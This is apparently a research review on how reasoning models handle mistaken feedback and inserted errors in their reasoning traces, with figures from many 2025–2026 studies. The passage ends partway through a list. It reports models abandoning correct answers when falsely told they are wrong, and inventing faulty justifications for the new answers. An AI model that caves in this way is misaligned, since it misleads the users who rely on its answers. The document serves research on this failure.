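# How reasoning models respond to wrong feedback, and whether accuracy rewards teach them to discount it

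## Feedback, reward and the ways an answer can change

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps, called the reasoning trace, before it answers. *Beyond Model Scaling* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as producing first the trace and then the answer, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with each token depending on all the text already in the model's context. The context holds the question and whatever the model has written so far. It can also hold text from somebody else, which is how an outside comment can change an answer.

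Reasoning models increasingly receive feedback on their answers, such as a failed test, a second model's objection to a step, or a person asking whether the model is sure. The model may correct a wrong answer in response, or replace a right answer with a wrong one if the feedback is mistaken. Some developers say that rewarding accurate answers during training teaches a model to give bad feedback less weight. Examining that claim requires distinguishing the feedback a model receives on an answer from the reward used to train it.

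Feedback is text from outside the model that judges or comments on its work and enters its context. A reward is a number that a training algorithm uses to update the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it responds to any text. The model never reads the reward. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) identify persistence as the main difference between feedback and reward in their survey, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*. A message that step 3 contains an error redirects one attempt and leaves the model unchanged for the next task, whereas a judgement that training turns into a weight update affects every later interaction. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that a right-or-wrong reward provides a single bit of information per attempt, while text can explain what went wrong.

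Rewards for reasoning models are often simple. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an early and influential reasoning model that its developers trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training favours the ones that score well. They used two types of reward, accuracy and format, for its precursor, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. The accuracy term is the part of a reward that depends on whether the final answer is correct. A composite reward is a sum of several terms, such as accuracy, format and length.

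### Where feedback comes from, what it contains and when it arrives

A verifier is a program or model that checks whether an answer or a step is correct, such as a test suite for code or a script that compares a number with the known solution. A proxy is a language model that gives feedback in place of a human. Feedback can also come from people, and each source goes wrong in its own way. Tayal and colleagues note that critique works less well when its source shares the blind spots of the model it criticises, which is an obvious worry with proxies. With tools, the more common problem is that the output is accurate but the model misidentifies the cause. The model also has only a description of the source to go on, and that description can be false or flattering.

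The content of feedback ranges from a bare verdict of right or wrong to a critique, which also gives reasons or a suggestion and may propose a different answer. On a yes/no question, a verdict of "wrong" amounts to suggesting the other answer, since only one alternative is left. Extra content can make a retry more successful, as in *Reasoning Jury* (2026), which uses a panel of models to find faults in reasoning traces. Retries guided by fuller feedback corrected 48.7% of 372 wrong answers and spoiled 3.6% of 505 correct ones, compared with 39.2% and 5.3% for retries guided only by markers of the suspect steps.

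Reasons can also make bad feedback more persuasive. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (Tang and Lin, 2026), an "expert" disagreed with every answer a model gave, right or wrong. Adding a short argument to the disagreement raised the rate at which five models switched answers by 12.7 to 35.6 points. Tang and Lin treat this as a warning sign more than a clean estimate of the argument's effect, because the amount of filler text in the prompts changed too.

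The last variable is when the feedback arrives. Most often it comes after the answer, and the model sees the question, its earlier answer and the comment before answering again. Many experiments leave out the reasoning behind the earlier answer, so the model must either work through the problem again or trust one of the two, the earlier answer or the comment. Feedback can also arrive during the reasoning, when a system pauses the model partway through its trace, inserts a comment and lets it continue. Or an experimenter can insert text into the trace without a label, so that a wrong step looks like the model's own work. This is a borderline case of feedback, but it belongs here because the model still has to notice that something in its context is wrong, without a label to show that the text came from someone else.

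### The four transitions

If the same rule is used to score answers before and after feedback, the model's answer to each question either stays correct, stays wrong, changes from correct to wrong, or changes from wrong to correct. Let *p* be the share of questions the model answers correctly before feedback, *h* the share of those correct answers that become wrong, and *c* the share of the initially wrong answers that become correct.

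| Before feedback | After feedback | Name | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Correct answer kept | *p*(1 − *h*) |
| Correct | Wrong | Harmful flip | *ph* |
| Wrong | Correct | Useful correction | (1 − *p*)*c* |
| Wrong | Wrong | Persistent error | (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) |

The two rows that end in a correct answer add up to the accuracy after feedback:

accuracy after feedback = *p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)*c*

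This follows from counting alone, so it holds for any set of questions with both answers recorded. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, derived it for models that review their own work. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, generalised it to any extra model call, provided the answers can be scored before and after the call.

An invented example shows why *p* matters so much. Suppose that some feedback makes models abandon 10% of their correct answers and fix 30% of their wrong ones, so *h* = 0.10 and *c* = 0.30. A weak model that starts with 400 of 1,000 questions right loses 40 correct answers and gains 180, so it finishes with 540, a gain of 14 percentage points. A strong model that starts with 900 right loses 90 and gains only 30, so it finishes with 840, a loss of 6 points. The strong model's score falls because it has few errors to fix and many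 correct answers to lose.

Gains and losses cancel when *ph* = (1 − *p*)*c*, that is, when *p* = *c*/(*h* + *c*). In the example that is 75%. Tang and Lin express the same condition as a ratio: feedback raises accuracy only if *c*/*h* exceeds *p*/(1 − *p*). For a model that is right 90% of the time, a wrong answer has to be nine times as likely to change as a right one merely to break even. (Their questions are all yes/no, so any change to a wrong answer corrects it.)

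Yang and colleagues tested something close to the invented case with models from 2024, though they only asked each question a second time and gave no outside feedback. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, GPT-4 Turbo changed 3.2% of its correct answers to wrong ones, and Llama3-8B-Instruct changed 8.3%. Yet GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%, while Llama's rose from 71.0% to 78.1% because it had more errors to fix and fixed a larger share of them.

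Telling a model that it is wrong can lower its accuracy even when that accuracy is already low, if *c* is small. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports on a chemistry model that got between 28% and 41% of its answers right after a neutral request to review them, depending on the stage of training. When told that it was wrong, it abandoned 22–32% of its correct answers and corrected only about 6% of the wrong ones. At those rates, the break-even accuracy is near 20%, which is below the model's starting accuracy, so the feedback made it less accurate overall.

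In a later paper, *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed that if a model revises repeatedly at constant rates, its accuracy converges to the break-even value, *c*/(*h* + *c*), whatever its starting accuracy. Both invented models would therefore approach 75%. The prediction fitted five rounds of self-review well across several models and datasets, but the paper did not test whether the rates stay constant under outside feedback.

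Published rates can mislead in a few ways, one of which is a misstated denominator. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) says in its text that 6.98% of Qwen3-max's initially correct biology answers became wrong after criticism. Its results table gives 6.98% as a share of all questions, and only that reading fits the reported change in accuracy. Since the model began with 51.16% correct, *h* was about 13.6%, nearly twice the figure in the text.

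Comparing accuracy before and after feedback can also mislead, because it shows only the difference between the numbers of corrections and harmful flips. Reitich reworks a published result in which GPT-4 went from 191 to 183 correct answers out of 200 after reviewing its own work. Those totals fit a model that made 8 harmful flips and no corrections, but also a very different one that made 17 harmful flips and 9 corrections.

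The rates also depend on the whole set-up, not only on the model. When Reitich gave Llama 3.2 another model's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems, Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers and spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones. The other model, Mistral, corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and spoiled 10 of its 173 right ones when it was given Llama's solutions. The quality of the solutions each model received presumably explains much of that gap. Feedback that calls correct work wrong is a false alarm, and *h* can fall because false alarms become rarer or because the model resists them better. Only better resistance would be evidence about what the model has learned, so for a fair comparison, two models should be given the same feedback.

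Some experiments use different feedback to measure the two rates. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) measures how often a model abandons correct answers after pushback that contains no new information, and how often it improves wrong answers when the user supplies relevant evidence. This is a sensible test of whether a model can tell good feedback from bad, but the two numbers can't be used together in the identity because they don't describe the same stream of comments.

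### How GRPO turns rewards into training

Much of the training at issue uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The procedure is short:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same question.
2. A reward function scores each attempt.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each score.
4. It divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread.

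The result is the attempt's advantage. *DAPO* (2025), a later refinement of the method, writes it as (*r* − mean)/std, where *r* is the attempt's reward. The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, within limits on how much the model can change in one step.

Suppose a model answers correctly, is wrongly told that it made a mistake, and makes four attempts at a reply. One attempt keeps the right answer and earns a reward of 1, while the other three give in and earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the attempt that kept the answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others gets about −0.58. Training therefore pushes the model towards keeping its answer. If instead the first answer was wrong, the feedback was right, and one attempt in four took the advice and reached the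 correct answer, the numbers are the same but training pushes the model towards taking advice. If all four attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to training. *RePO* (2025) describes this weakness for questions that are far too easy or far too hard.

An accuracy term could therefore teach a model to resist bad feedback and still use good feedback, but it depends only on whether the final answer is right. In the version that Wang and colleagues use, every token in an attempt receives the same advantage. An attempt that rechecked the algebra and rejected the comment on its merits scores the same as one that ignored the comment out of habit, provided both end on the right answer. Xu and colleagues add that a reward on the final answer is the same whether the answer was right all along or the model repaired it, and they argue that such a reward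 can therefore increase useful corrections and harmful flips together.

### The question for the experiments

Rewarding accuracy may lower *h*, but it may also lower *c*. Discounting feedback means giving it less weight than it is presented as deserving, or ignoring it entirely, and the easiest way to do this is to discount all feedback, right or wrong. A model that ignores all feedback has *h* = 0 and *c* = 0, so its accuracy stays at *p*. In the invented example, this would raise the strong model's accuracy from 84% to 90%, so a reward for accuracy alone could favour ignoring feedback there. The weak model's accuracy would fall by 14 points.

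The two rates tend to move together under simple interventions such as prompting. When Yang and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, prompted Llama3-8B-Instruct to be confident in its answers, *h* fell from 9.1% to 3.8% on average over three benchmarks, but *c* also fell, from 29.3% to 14.6%. A prompt to look for errors raised *c* to 48.7% and *h* to 32.2%. They avoided this trade-off with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model studied examples of both correct and incorrect first answers together with the right final answer. A reward that checks only the final answer doesn't provide such explicit examples.

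A higher score after feedback would not show that the model had learned to discount wrong feedback, because accuracy training may only make it better at the questions. If the weak model's *p* rose from 40% to 60% with *h* and *c* unchanged, its accuracy after feedback would rise from 54% to 66%, but it would be as easy to mislead as before. It would be more informative to train the same model with and without the accuracy term, give both versions the same good and bad feedback, and report *h* and *c* separately.

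## Telling a model that its correct answer is wrong

The most direct way to measure *h*, the share of correct answers that feedback turns into wrong ones, is to tell a model that its correct answer is wrong. Several teams have run this test on reasoning models since 2025 and found rates from about 5% to more than half. Much of that spread probably comes from what the message said, how often the researchers sent it and which questions they used.

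### A single false denial

In *Reasoning Models Are More Easily Gaslighted Than You Think*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested three models that can read images: OpenAI's o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three date from the first half of 2025 and are now several generations old. The questions came from MMMU (university exam questions with pictures), MathVista (mathematics problems built on plots, tables and geometric figures) and CharXiv (questions about charts in scientific papers). Whenever a model's first answer was right, the researchers replied with a confident denial such as "No, that's incorrect. Please verify your answer." The denial gave no reason or alternative answer.

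Average accuracy over the three sets fell from 73.2% to 47.6% for o4-mini, from 67.8% to 41.1% for Claude and from 69.3% to 40.5% for Gemini. Only correct answers got a second turn, so each drop consists entirely of harmful flips. Dividing it by the starting accuracy gives an *h* of about 35% for o4-mini, 39% for Claude and 42% for Gemini. Qwen3-max's *h* on ReCrit's biology questions was only about 14%. The rate also depends on the material, as Claude lost 27% of its correct answers on MathVista and 52% on CharXiv.

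The models usually gave reasons for their new answers. In one geometry problem, all three changed their answer from the correct radius of 5 to 4, and each gave a faulty new justification.

The experiment has no neutral second turn to compare with. Some correct answers would presumably have changed even if the researchers had only asked the models to check their work, and the measured *h* includes those changes.

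Zhu and colleagues then used the results to build a harder test, GaslightingBench-R. They scored each question by the number of the three models that were right before the denial minus the number still right after it, so a question that all three got right and then wrong scores 3. They selected 1,025 questions across 21 categories, giving priority to those with high scores. On this set, the same three models' accuracy fell by more than 53 points on average.

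That figure isn't the general rate at which reasoning models give in, because the researchers selected questions that had produced flips. Suppose each model abandoned 39% of its correct answers at random. Among questions that all three models first got right, about a third would still show two or three flips, and the flip rate within that third would be 72%. If the scores on GaslightingBench-R come from the same responses used to select the questions, they are partly inflated by chance. A fresh run would remove that inflation, but the set would still favour questions on which these models are especially likely to flip. It can serve as a stress test, which is how its makers describe it, but not as an estimate of *h* for ordinary questions.

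### Repeated pressure and later models

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested nine reasoning models, from DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) to GPT-5.2 (December 2025), on 700 multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, common sense and popular misconceptions. When a model's first answer was correct, they sent it eight follow-up messages in random order in the same conversation. In two of the messages, the user only expresses doubt or disagreement, such as "Are you sure?". In four others, the user says they feel misled, insults the answer, claims expertise or claims that most people disagree. In the last two, the user names a specific wrong option, suggesting it in one and pretending in the other that the model had already chosen it.

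| Model | Correct first answers | Became wrong at least once | Share | Average accuracy over the follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 664 | 347 | 52% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 643 | 260 | 40% | 89.9% |
| Qwen-3 | 629 | 128 | 20% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 640 | 103 | 16% | 96.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 647 | 92 | 14% | 97.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 576 | 76 | 13% | 96.3% |
| Grok 3 | 597 | 39 | 7% | 97.7% |
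| GPT-5.1 | 578 | 33 | 6% | 98.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 621 | 30 | 5% | 98.5% |

The "share" column counts a model as having flipped if any of eight messages got it to change its answer, so the figures aren't comparable with those from the earlier test, which used a single denial. Many of these flips were temporary. In every model, the most common pattern was to switch to a wrong answer, keep it for at least two rounds and then return to the right one.

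The follow-up averages in the last column cover only questions that each model first answered correctly. For all nine models, the conversations in Li and colleagues' flip counts add up to exactly the number of initially correct answers. GPT-5.2 got 82.3% of all the questions right at first, and its follow-up average of 96.3% is therefore a drop of 3.7 points from 100%. Li and colleagues suggest that models with this pattern used the extra turns to recover from errors, but the follow-ups included none of the questions the models first got wrong.

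Their main conclusion is that reasoning models hold their answers better than GPT-4o, an older model without this training. Eight of the nine did significantly better on a score that penalises early flips most heavily, though the differences were small, between 0.12 and 0.40 standard deviations. Claude 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 had lower average accuracy than GPT-4o (91.3%), although the difference was not significant for DeepSeek-R1.

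DeepSeek used accuracy rewards in developing DeepSeek-R1, but the model still gave up 40% of its correct answers at some point. Such rewards evidently don't guarantee that a model will resist wrong feedback. The comparison can't show whether R1 would have done worse without them, and Li and colleagues only speculate that training objectives explain the two weak results.

They also sort the failures into five types:

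- *Self-doubt*: the model gives way to simple doubt or disagreement.
- *Social conformity*: it gives way to an expert, a majority or a false agreement.
- *Suggestion hijacking*: it adopts a wrong option that the user suggests.
- *Emotional susceptibility*: it gives way to disappointment or rudeness.
- *Reasoning fatigue*: its answers swing back and forth, or collapse late in the conversation.

Self-doubt and social conformity account for half of the 1,347 failures listed. These counts are weaker evidence about causes than the type names imply, because the first four types depend on which message came before the model changed its answer. Self-doubt covers two of the eight messages, social conformity three, and suggestion hijacking one. Per message, there were about 169 failures for self-doubt, 155 for suggestion hijacking, 139 for emotional susceptibility and 112 for social conformity. Suggesting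 a particular wrong answer therefore caused nearly as many failures per message as expressing plain doubt, and social pressure caused the fewest.

The fatigue category adds no separate evidence. For every model, its count equals the number of conversations in which the answer kept switching, so it seems to be a second label for conversations already counted under another type. Without it, 1,108 conversations contain a flip, and 607 of them come from Claude 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, so the totals mostly describe those two models.

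A model that weighed feedback sensibly would more often change answers it had reason to doubt. Li and colleagues tested something close to this by dividing 579 correct answers into three equal groups by confidence, estimated from the probabilities the model gave its answer. The model changed 9.3% of the answers in the least confident group (about 18) and 6.2% in the most confident group (about 12). That difference is too small to support a conclusion, and the confidence scores were nearly as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

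A flipped answer may not reflect changed reasoning. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports cases in which the reasoning trace stays factually correct throughout the conversation while the stated answer becomes wrong.

Most of the models in the table seem much less likely to abandon correct answers than the three from early 2025, but they were asked easier questions that needed no images. *Spatiotemporal Sycophancy* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on questions about videos and again found that they often abandoned correct answers. Its 1,013 questions are a better sample than GaslightingBench-R in one respect, because two people screened them for clear visual evidence and nobody selected them for producing flips. The feedback asserted a specific wrong answer and took the form of a flat denial, an expert's correction or an expression of disappointment. Gemini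 3 Pro, from late 2025, fell from 68.8% accuracy to 31.1%, which means that it abandoned 54.8% of its correct answers. A version of Qwen3-VL-235B tuned to follow instructions, rather than for long reasoning, abandoned 71.9%.

Gemini lost 74% of its correct answers when the questions were multiple-choice and 36% when it answered in its own words. The two sets contain different questions, so the format may not explain the whole difference. Instructing the models in advance to stay with the visual evidence cut the overall share of correct answers lost to 8.7% for Gemini but only to 64.0% for Qwen. The instruction may have made Gemini better at judging the user's claim or less responsive to any correction, and a test that challenges only correct answers can't show which.

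### Feedback sent whether or not the answer is right

In all the tests so far, the feedback is false in every case that is scored, so a model does best by never changing its answer. Suppose that two models each get 70% of their first answers right. One ignores all feedback, while the other abandons 5% of its correct answers and fixes 60% of its wrong ones when told they are wrong. On a benchmark restricted to initially correct answers, the first model gets a perfect score and the second scores 95%, which makes it look slightly gullible. If wrong answers received the same feedback, the first model would finish at 70% and the second at 84.5%. This is a practical problem because some models do resist correct feedback. Selecting questions because models fail on them distorts the results further, since it discards many of the cases in which the models held firm.

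*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, from October 2026, avoids this restriction. The researchers sent the same messages whatever the first answer was, and they counted flips in both directions. Their model had to predict the main product of a chemical reaction, and they tested it on 5,000 reactions after each of three training stages:

1. *Imitation.* They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 40,000 explanations of reactions written by a larger model, Kimi K3, which could see the correct product as it wrote.
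2. *Training on its own successes.* The model attempted each training reaction eight times, and the researchers trained it further on attempts that reached the correct product.
3. *Preference optimization.* They paired a correct attempt with an incorrect one at the same reaction and trained the model to make the correct attempt more likely relative to the other. As the incorrect one, they picked the attempt whose product most resembled the right answer.

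The neutral message asked the model to review its work and either keep or change its answer. The negative message said the answer was incorrect and asked the model to find where its reasoning went wrong and give the correct product. The software that assembles the conversation removes earlier reasoning traces, so the model could no longer see that reasoning.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
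| Correct first answers (*p*) | 28.7% | 38.9% | 41.6% |
| Correct answers lost after neutral review | 5.7% | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| Correct answers lost after "incorrect" (*h*) | 31.0% | 21.5% | 32.3% |
| Wrong answers repaired after neutral review | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| Wrong answers repaired after "incorrect" (*c*) | 6.3% | 6.0% | 6.4% |
| Accuracy after neutral review | 28.0% | 38.3% | 41.1% |
| Accuracy after "incorrect" | 24.3% | 34.2% | 31.9% |

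The identity from the previous section reproduces the last row. At stage 1, correct answers that the model keeps contribute 0.287 × 0.690 and wrong answers that it corrects contribute 0.713 × 0.063, for a final accuracy of 24.3%. Accuracy after a neutral review is 28.0%, so the claim of error lowers it by 3.7 points. At stage 3 the claim lowers accuracy by 9.2 points, which leaves the model less accurate than at stage 2 under the same message, even though its first answers were better.

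At stage 1 the message was true for 71% of the answers, so the model had good reason to doubt them, but it struggled to find better ones. When it answered again from scratch, without any feedback or access to its earlier answer, it got 17.2% of the previously wrong reactions right, nearly three times the share it corrected after being told it was wrong.

The fresh attempts also show how much a baseline can matter. At stage 1, 41.8% of the correct answers became wrong on a fresh attempt, compared with 31.0% after the negative message. The model reached many of those correct answers only some of the time. By stage 3, 25.1% became wrong on a fresh attempt and 32.3% after the message, so the claim of error was now making the model change answers it would otherwise have repeated.

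The loss is largest after preference optimization (stage 3) partly because the model then has more correct answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to repair. Its flip rates are almost the same as at stage 1. If it had kept its stage 1 rates for both messages, the loss at stage 3's accuracy would have been 7.6 points, so the higher accuracy accounts for 3.9 of the 5.5 points by which the loss grew.

The paper argues that the loss can't grow only because the model has more correct answers to lose, since it also rises as a share of baseline accuracy, from 13% at stage 1 to 22% at stage 3. The conclusion is right, but this comparison exaggerates the change. Wrong answers that the model corrects offset part of the loss, and they offset more of it at stage 1, when the model has more wrong answers to correct.

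The model's behaviour changed between stages 2 and 3. Training on its own successes had reduced the share of correct answers it gave up from 31.0% to 21.5%, and preference optimization raised it to 32.3%. With stage 2's rates, the loss at stage 3 would have been about 4.8 points instead of 9.2. Nobody has established the cause. The researchers suspect that the model never learned when and how to revise, since only 11% of the explanations it imitated contain a phrase such as "wait" or "let me reconsider". That might explain why it revises badly in general, but not why stage 3 was worse than stage 2, because the share of traces with such phrases barely changed between stages. The researchers trained each stage only once, so another run might come out differently.

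Stages 2 and 3 both favoured attempts that reached the correct answer. They closely resemble reinforcement learning with an accuracy term, though neither is an example of it. One stage lowered *h* and the other raised it. In this experiment, such training didn't reliably teach the model how much weight to give a comment, which is unsurprising because neither stage included any feedback on the model's answers.

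### The claim of error and the content of a critique

The messages so far mostly assert that the model is wrong without saying why. Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, compared such messages with critiques of the model's reasoning. Their questions are about cause and effect, and the tempting wrong answer mistakes correlation for causation. Most of the paper is about correcting wrong answers, but it also measures harmful flips, which it calls "false flips".

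The first false-flip test used 20 correct answers from each of six models. Asking "Are you sure?" overturned none for four models, one for GPT-4 Turbo and four for GPT-5.2. Chang and Geng infer from this that more capable models are more vulnerable, but 20 cases are far too few to show this. Four flips in 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 42%, and no flips in 20 with a rate as high as 16%. The same table lists flip rates of 0.5% and 8% for their causal critique, although rates based on 20 cases can only be multiples of 5%. In a later run with about 49 correct answers, "Are you sure?" overturned none of GPT-5.2's.

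That later run is more useful because it varied the claim of error and the critique separately. For GPT-4 Turbo, it also measured how many of 170 wrong answers the model corrected after each message.

| Message | GPT-4 Turbo: wrong answers repaired | GPT-4 Turbo: correct answers lost | GPT-5.2: correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 53.5% | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| Told "incorrect", no critique | 81.8% | 30.6% | 30.0% |
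| Told "incorrect", with a critique based on the benchmark's solution | 89.4% | 6.1% | 14.3% |
| Told "incorrect", with a causal critique by another model | 84.7% | 10.2% | 27.1% |
| Causal critique by another model, no claim of error | 55.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Non-causal critique of similar length, no claim of error | 34.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Both models abandoned about 30% of their correct answers when told only that the answer was wrong, and none when given critiques without that claim. Adding the claim to the causal critique also raised GPT-4 Turbo's repair rate from 55.9% to 84.7%. Like the confidence prompts in the previous section, the claim moves *h* and *c* together.

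Adding the benchmark's reasoning to the bare claim of error raised GPT-4 Turbo's repairs from 81.8% to 89.4% and cut its harmful flips from 30.6% to 6.1%. Both improvements are what one would expect if the model used the reasons to judge whether the verdict was correct. Tang and Lin's short arguments made models give in more often, but those arguments opposed every answer, right or wrong. A causal critique by another model made little difference for GPT-5.2, which lost 27.1% of its correct answers instead of 30.0%.

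GPT-4 Turbo initially answered 87.5% of the questions correctly. At the rates in the table, responding to every answer with the bare claim would reduce its accuracy to 71.0%, and responding with the causal critique without the claim would raise it to 94.5%. The second figure is uncertain because it rests on seeing no flips in 49 cases. A true flip rate of 7% would also be compatible with that result, and would leave accuracy almost unchanged at about 88%.

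GPT-4 Turbo dates from April 2024 and isn't a reasoning model in the sense used here, although Chang and Geng call it "reasoning-heavy". GPT-5.2 is a reasoning model, but it failed 3.7% of the questions in February 2026 and about 99% in April with the same prompt and scoring. Chang and Geng suggest that the provider may have changed the model behind the interface, and they warn against comparing the two runs. The April run produced fewer than 20 correct answers to 1,360 questions, so the 49 that the false-flip test needed presumably came from the February run.

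The zeros for critiques without a claim of error could also be due to the critic, GPT-4o. It read the model's reasoning before commenting and may have found less to object to when the reasoning was sound. In that case, *h* fell because there were fewer mistaken objections, and the experiment largely didn't test whether the models resist them. A better test would pair every correct answer with a mistaken critique of equal force.

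## Wrong steps placed inside the model's reasoning

In the experiments described so far, the model received wrong feedback after it had finished an answer. When an error is placed in the middle of the reasoning trace instead, the model tends to treat it as work already done. If the trace contains 3 + 4 = 6, the next step will probably use the 6 and carry the mistake into the conclusion. The model may still notice the error and go back without being asked, or it may finish the faulty trace and then write a correct answer anyway.

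### Recoverability and guidability

*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) tested 15 open models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on two abilities. Recoverability is a model's ability to return to its own correct reasoning after misleading text. Guidability is its ability to use correct but unfinished reasoning from a stronger model to solve a problem it can't solve alone. A failure to recover is a harmful flip, and a success with guidance is close to a useful correction.

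The recoverability test works as follows:

1. The model solves a question correctly, and the researchers cut off its trace after 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80% of its length.
2. They add the phrase "Wait. Let me think" and the first fifth of a trace that the same model wrote for a different question.
3. The model continues from there and answers the original question.

A model that follows the inserted text will solve the wrong problem, so the researchers don't need to check whether the text is misleading. The source of the text matters little. When the researchers took it from five other models instead, the score changed by less than 5 points for 14 of the 15 models.

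For the main comparison in mathematics, Li and Goyal used 200 questions that every model had solved in eight out of eight attempts. With the inserted text, the models answered 74.9% of these questions correctly on average. In the same test on coding questions, the average was 59.1%. The table shows the mathematics results for eight of the models.

| Model | Average benchmark score | Recovered, all positions | Recovered, text inserted at the start | Same, after the original first paragraph |
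|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 47.5% | 60.6% | 44.0% | 89.0% |
| DeepMath-1.5B | 54.8% | 88.0% | 71.5% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9% | 98.4% | 97.0% | 100.0% |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3% | 29.3% | 18.0% | 58.0% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 72.3% | 69.8% | 21.0% | 74.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.5% | 79.7% | 53.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0% | 71.8% | 32.5% | 75.0% |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6% | 33.4% | 16.5% | 55.0% |

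Benchmark scores don't seem to predict recovery. Li and Goyal highlight that models with higher scores are often more fragile, and the contrast between AM-Thinking-32B and Qwen3-1.7B is striking, but the overall trend is weak. Across all 15 models, the correlation between benchmark score and recovery in mathematics is about −0.2, and it disappears without AM-Thinking-32B. In coding, the correlation across 14 models is about −0.4, which could still be due to chance.

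The position of the inserted text matters more consistently. Average recovery was 56% when the text came at the start and 77% when it came a fifth of the way through. This surprised the researchers, because the opening of a trace usually does little more than restate the question. So they repeated the test but kept the first paragraph of the original trace, and average recovery at the start position rose from 56% to 84%.

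They report that, averaged over all positions, recovery then exceeded 83.5% for every model except LIMO-32B and AM-Thinking-32B. Their detailed results show a third exception, QwQ-32B at 79.0%, and Qwen3-32B is at exactly 83.5%. They argue that restating the problem helps because it gives the model something to return to, even though it adds no information. This is plausible, but the experiment can't distinguish the effect of restating the question from the effect of having any on-topic text before the distraction begins.

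Results also changed at later positions, where keeping the first paragraph should make no difference because a trace cut at 20% or later should already include it. R1-Qwen-1.5B gained 28 points at the 20% position, and Qwen3-30B-A3B lost 29.5 at the 80% position. The two versions of the test presumably differed in some other way, so the results at the start position are the clearest evidence for the explanation.

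To test guidability, Li and Goyal chose questions that a model had solved at most once in eight attempts. They began the model's reasoning with the first 20 to 80% of a correct solution by DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B or QwQ-32B. Only ten models had enough of these hard questions in mathematics. No model solved more than 9.2% of the questions that were hard for all ten. Scores reached 35.0% when each model had its own set of hard questions, but many of those successes required little reasoning, because 18.6% of the partial solutions already contained the answer.

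The models could have followed good advice and still scored this low, just as someone can follow the first fifth of a difficult proof and fail to finish it. On questions they could already solve alone, the models still answered at least 98% correctly when given text from another model. Guidability therefore measures ability as well as willingness to use help, so it is a rough stand-in for *c*, the rate of useful corrections.

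### What training did to recovery

Developers made two of the 15 models, DeepScaleR-1.5B and DeepMath-1.5B, by training R1-Qwen-1.5B further with reinforcement learning on mathematics. Comparing them with R1-Qwen-1.5B gives some evidence about the effect of accuracy rewards. Recovery, the ability to leave bad text behind, rose from 60.6% to 82.4% for DeepScaleR and 88.0% for DeepMath in mathematics, and from 40.6% to 65.1% and 74.6% in coding. Guidability, the ability to use good text, hardly changed, going from 24.1% to 23.2% and 20.9% in coding.

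Li and Goyal also ran a controlled experiment, in which they trained small Qwen2.5 models to imitate correct traces by AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B. The students of AM-Thinking-32B recovered less often than the others, although their benchmark scores were similar and the training data contained no wrong answers. They then trained these weaker students with GRPO on mathematics problems. Recoverability rose by 15.3–28.9%, which closed the gap to the other students, while benchmark scores rose by 5.4–7.6% and guidability by 8.3–8.7%.

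This is the best evidence so far that rewarding correct answers (presumably what the GRPO reward did) can make a model harder to mislead. Here the model improved without getting worse at using good text. Li and Goyal suggest that imitation shows a model only successful reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning lets it fail and rewards it for recovering.

Part of the gain may come from better mathematical ability, since models recover more often on questions they solve reliably. R1-Qwen-1.5B recovered in 58.9% of cases on questions it had solved eight times out of eight, and in 16.1% on those it had solved once. The study also didn't compare the accuracy reward with any other reward. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee recovery either, since AM-Thinking-32B had gone through it on 54,000 mathematics and coding questions.

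### Other kinds of inserted error

A study from February 2026 found much stronger recovery. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, edited the traces of nine open models at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. They made seven kinds of edit:

- *Harmless*: a correct step by another model, or a paraphrase of the whole trace up to that point.
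- *Noise*: random characters, or a paragraph from Wikipedia.
- *Misleading*: a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, or the opening of a trace on an unrelated topic.

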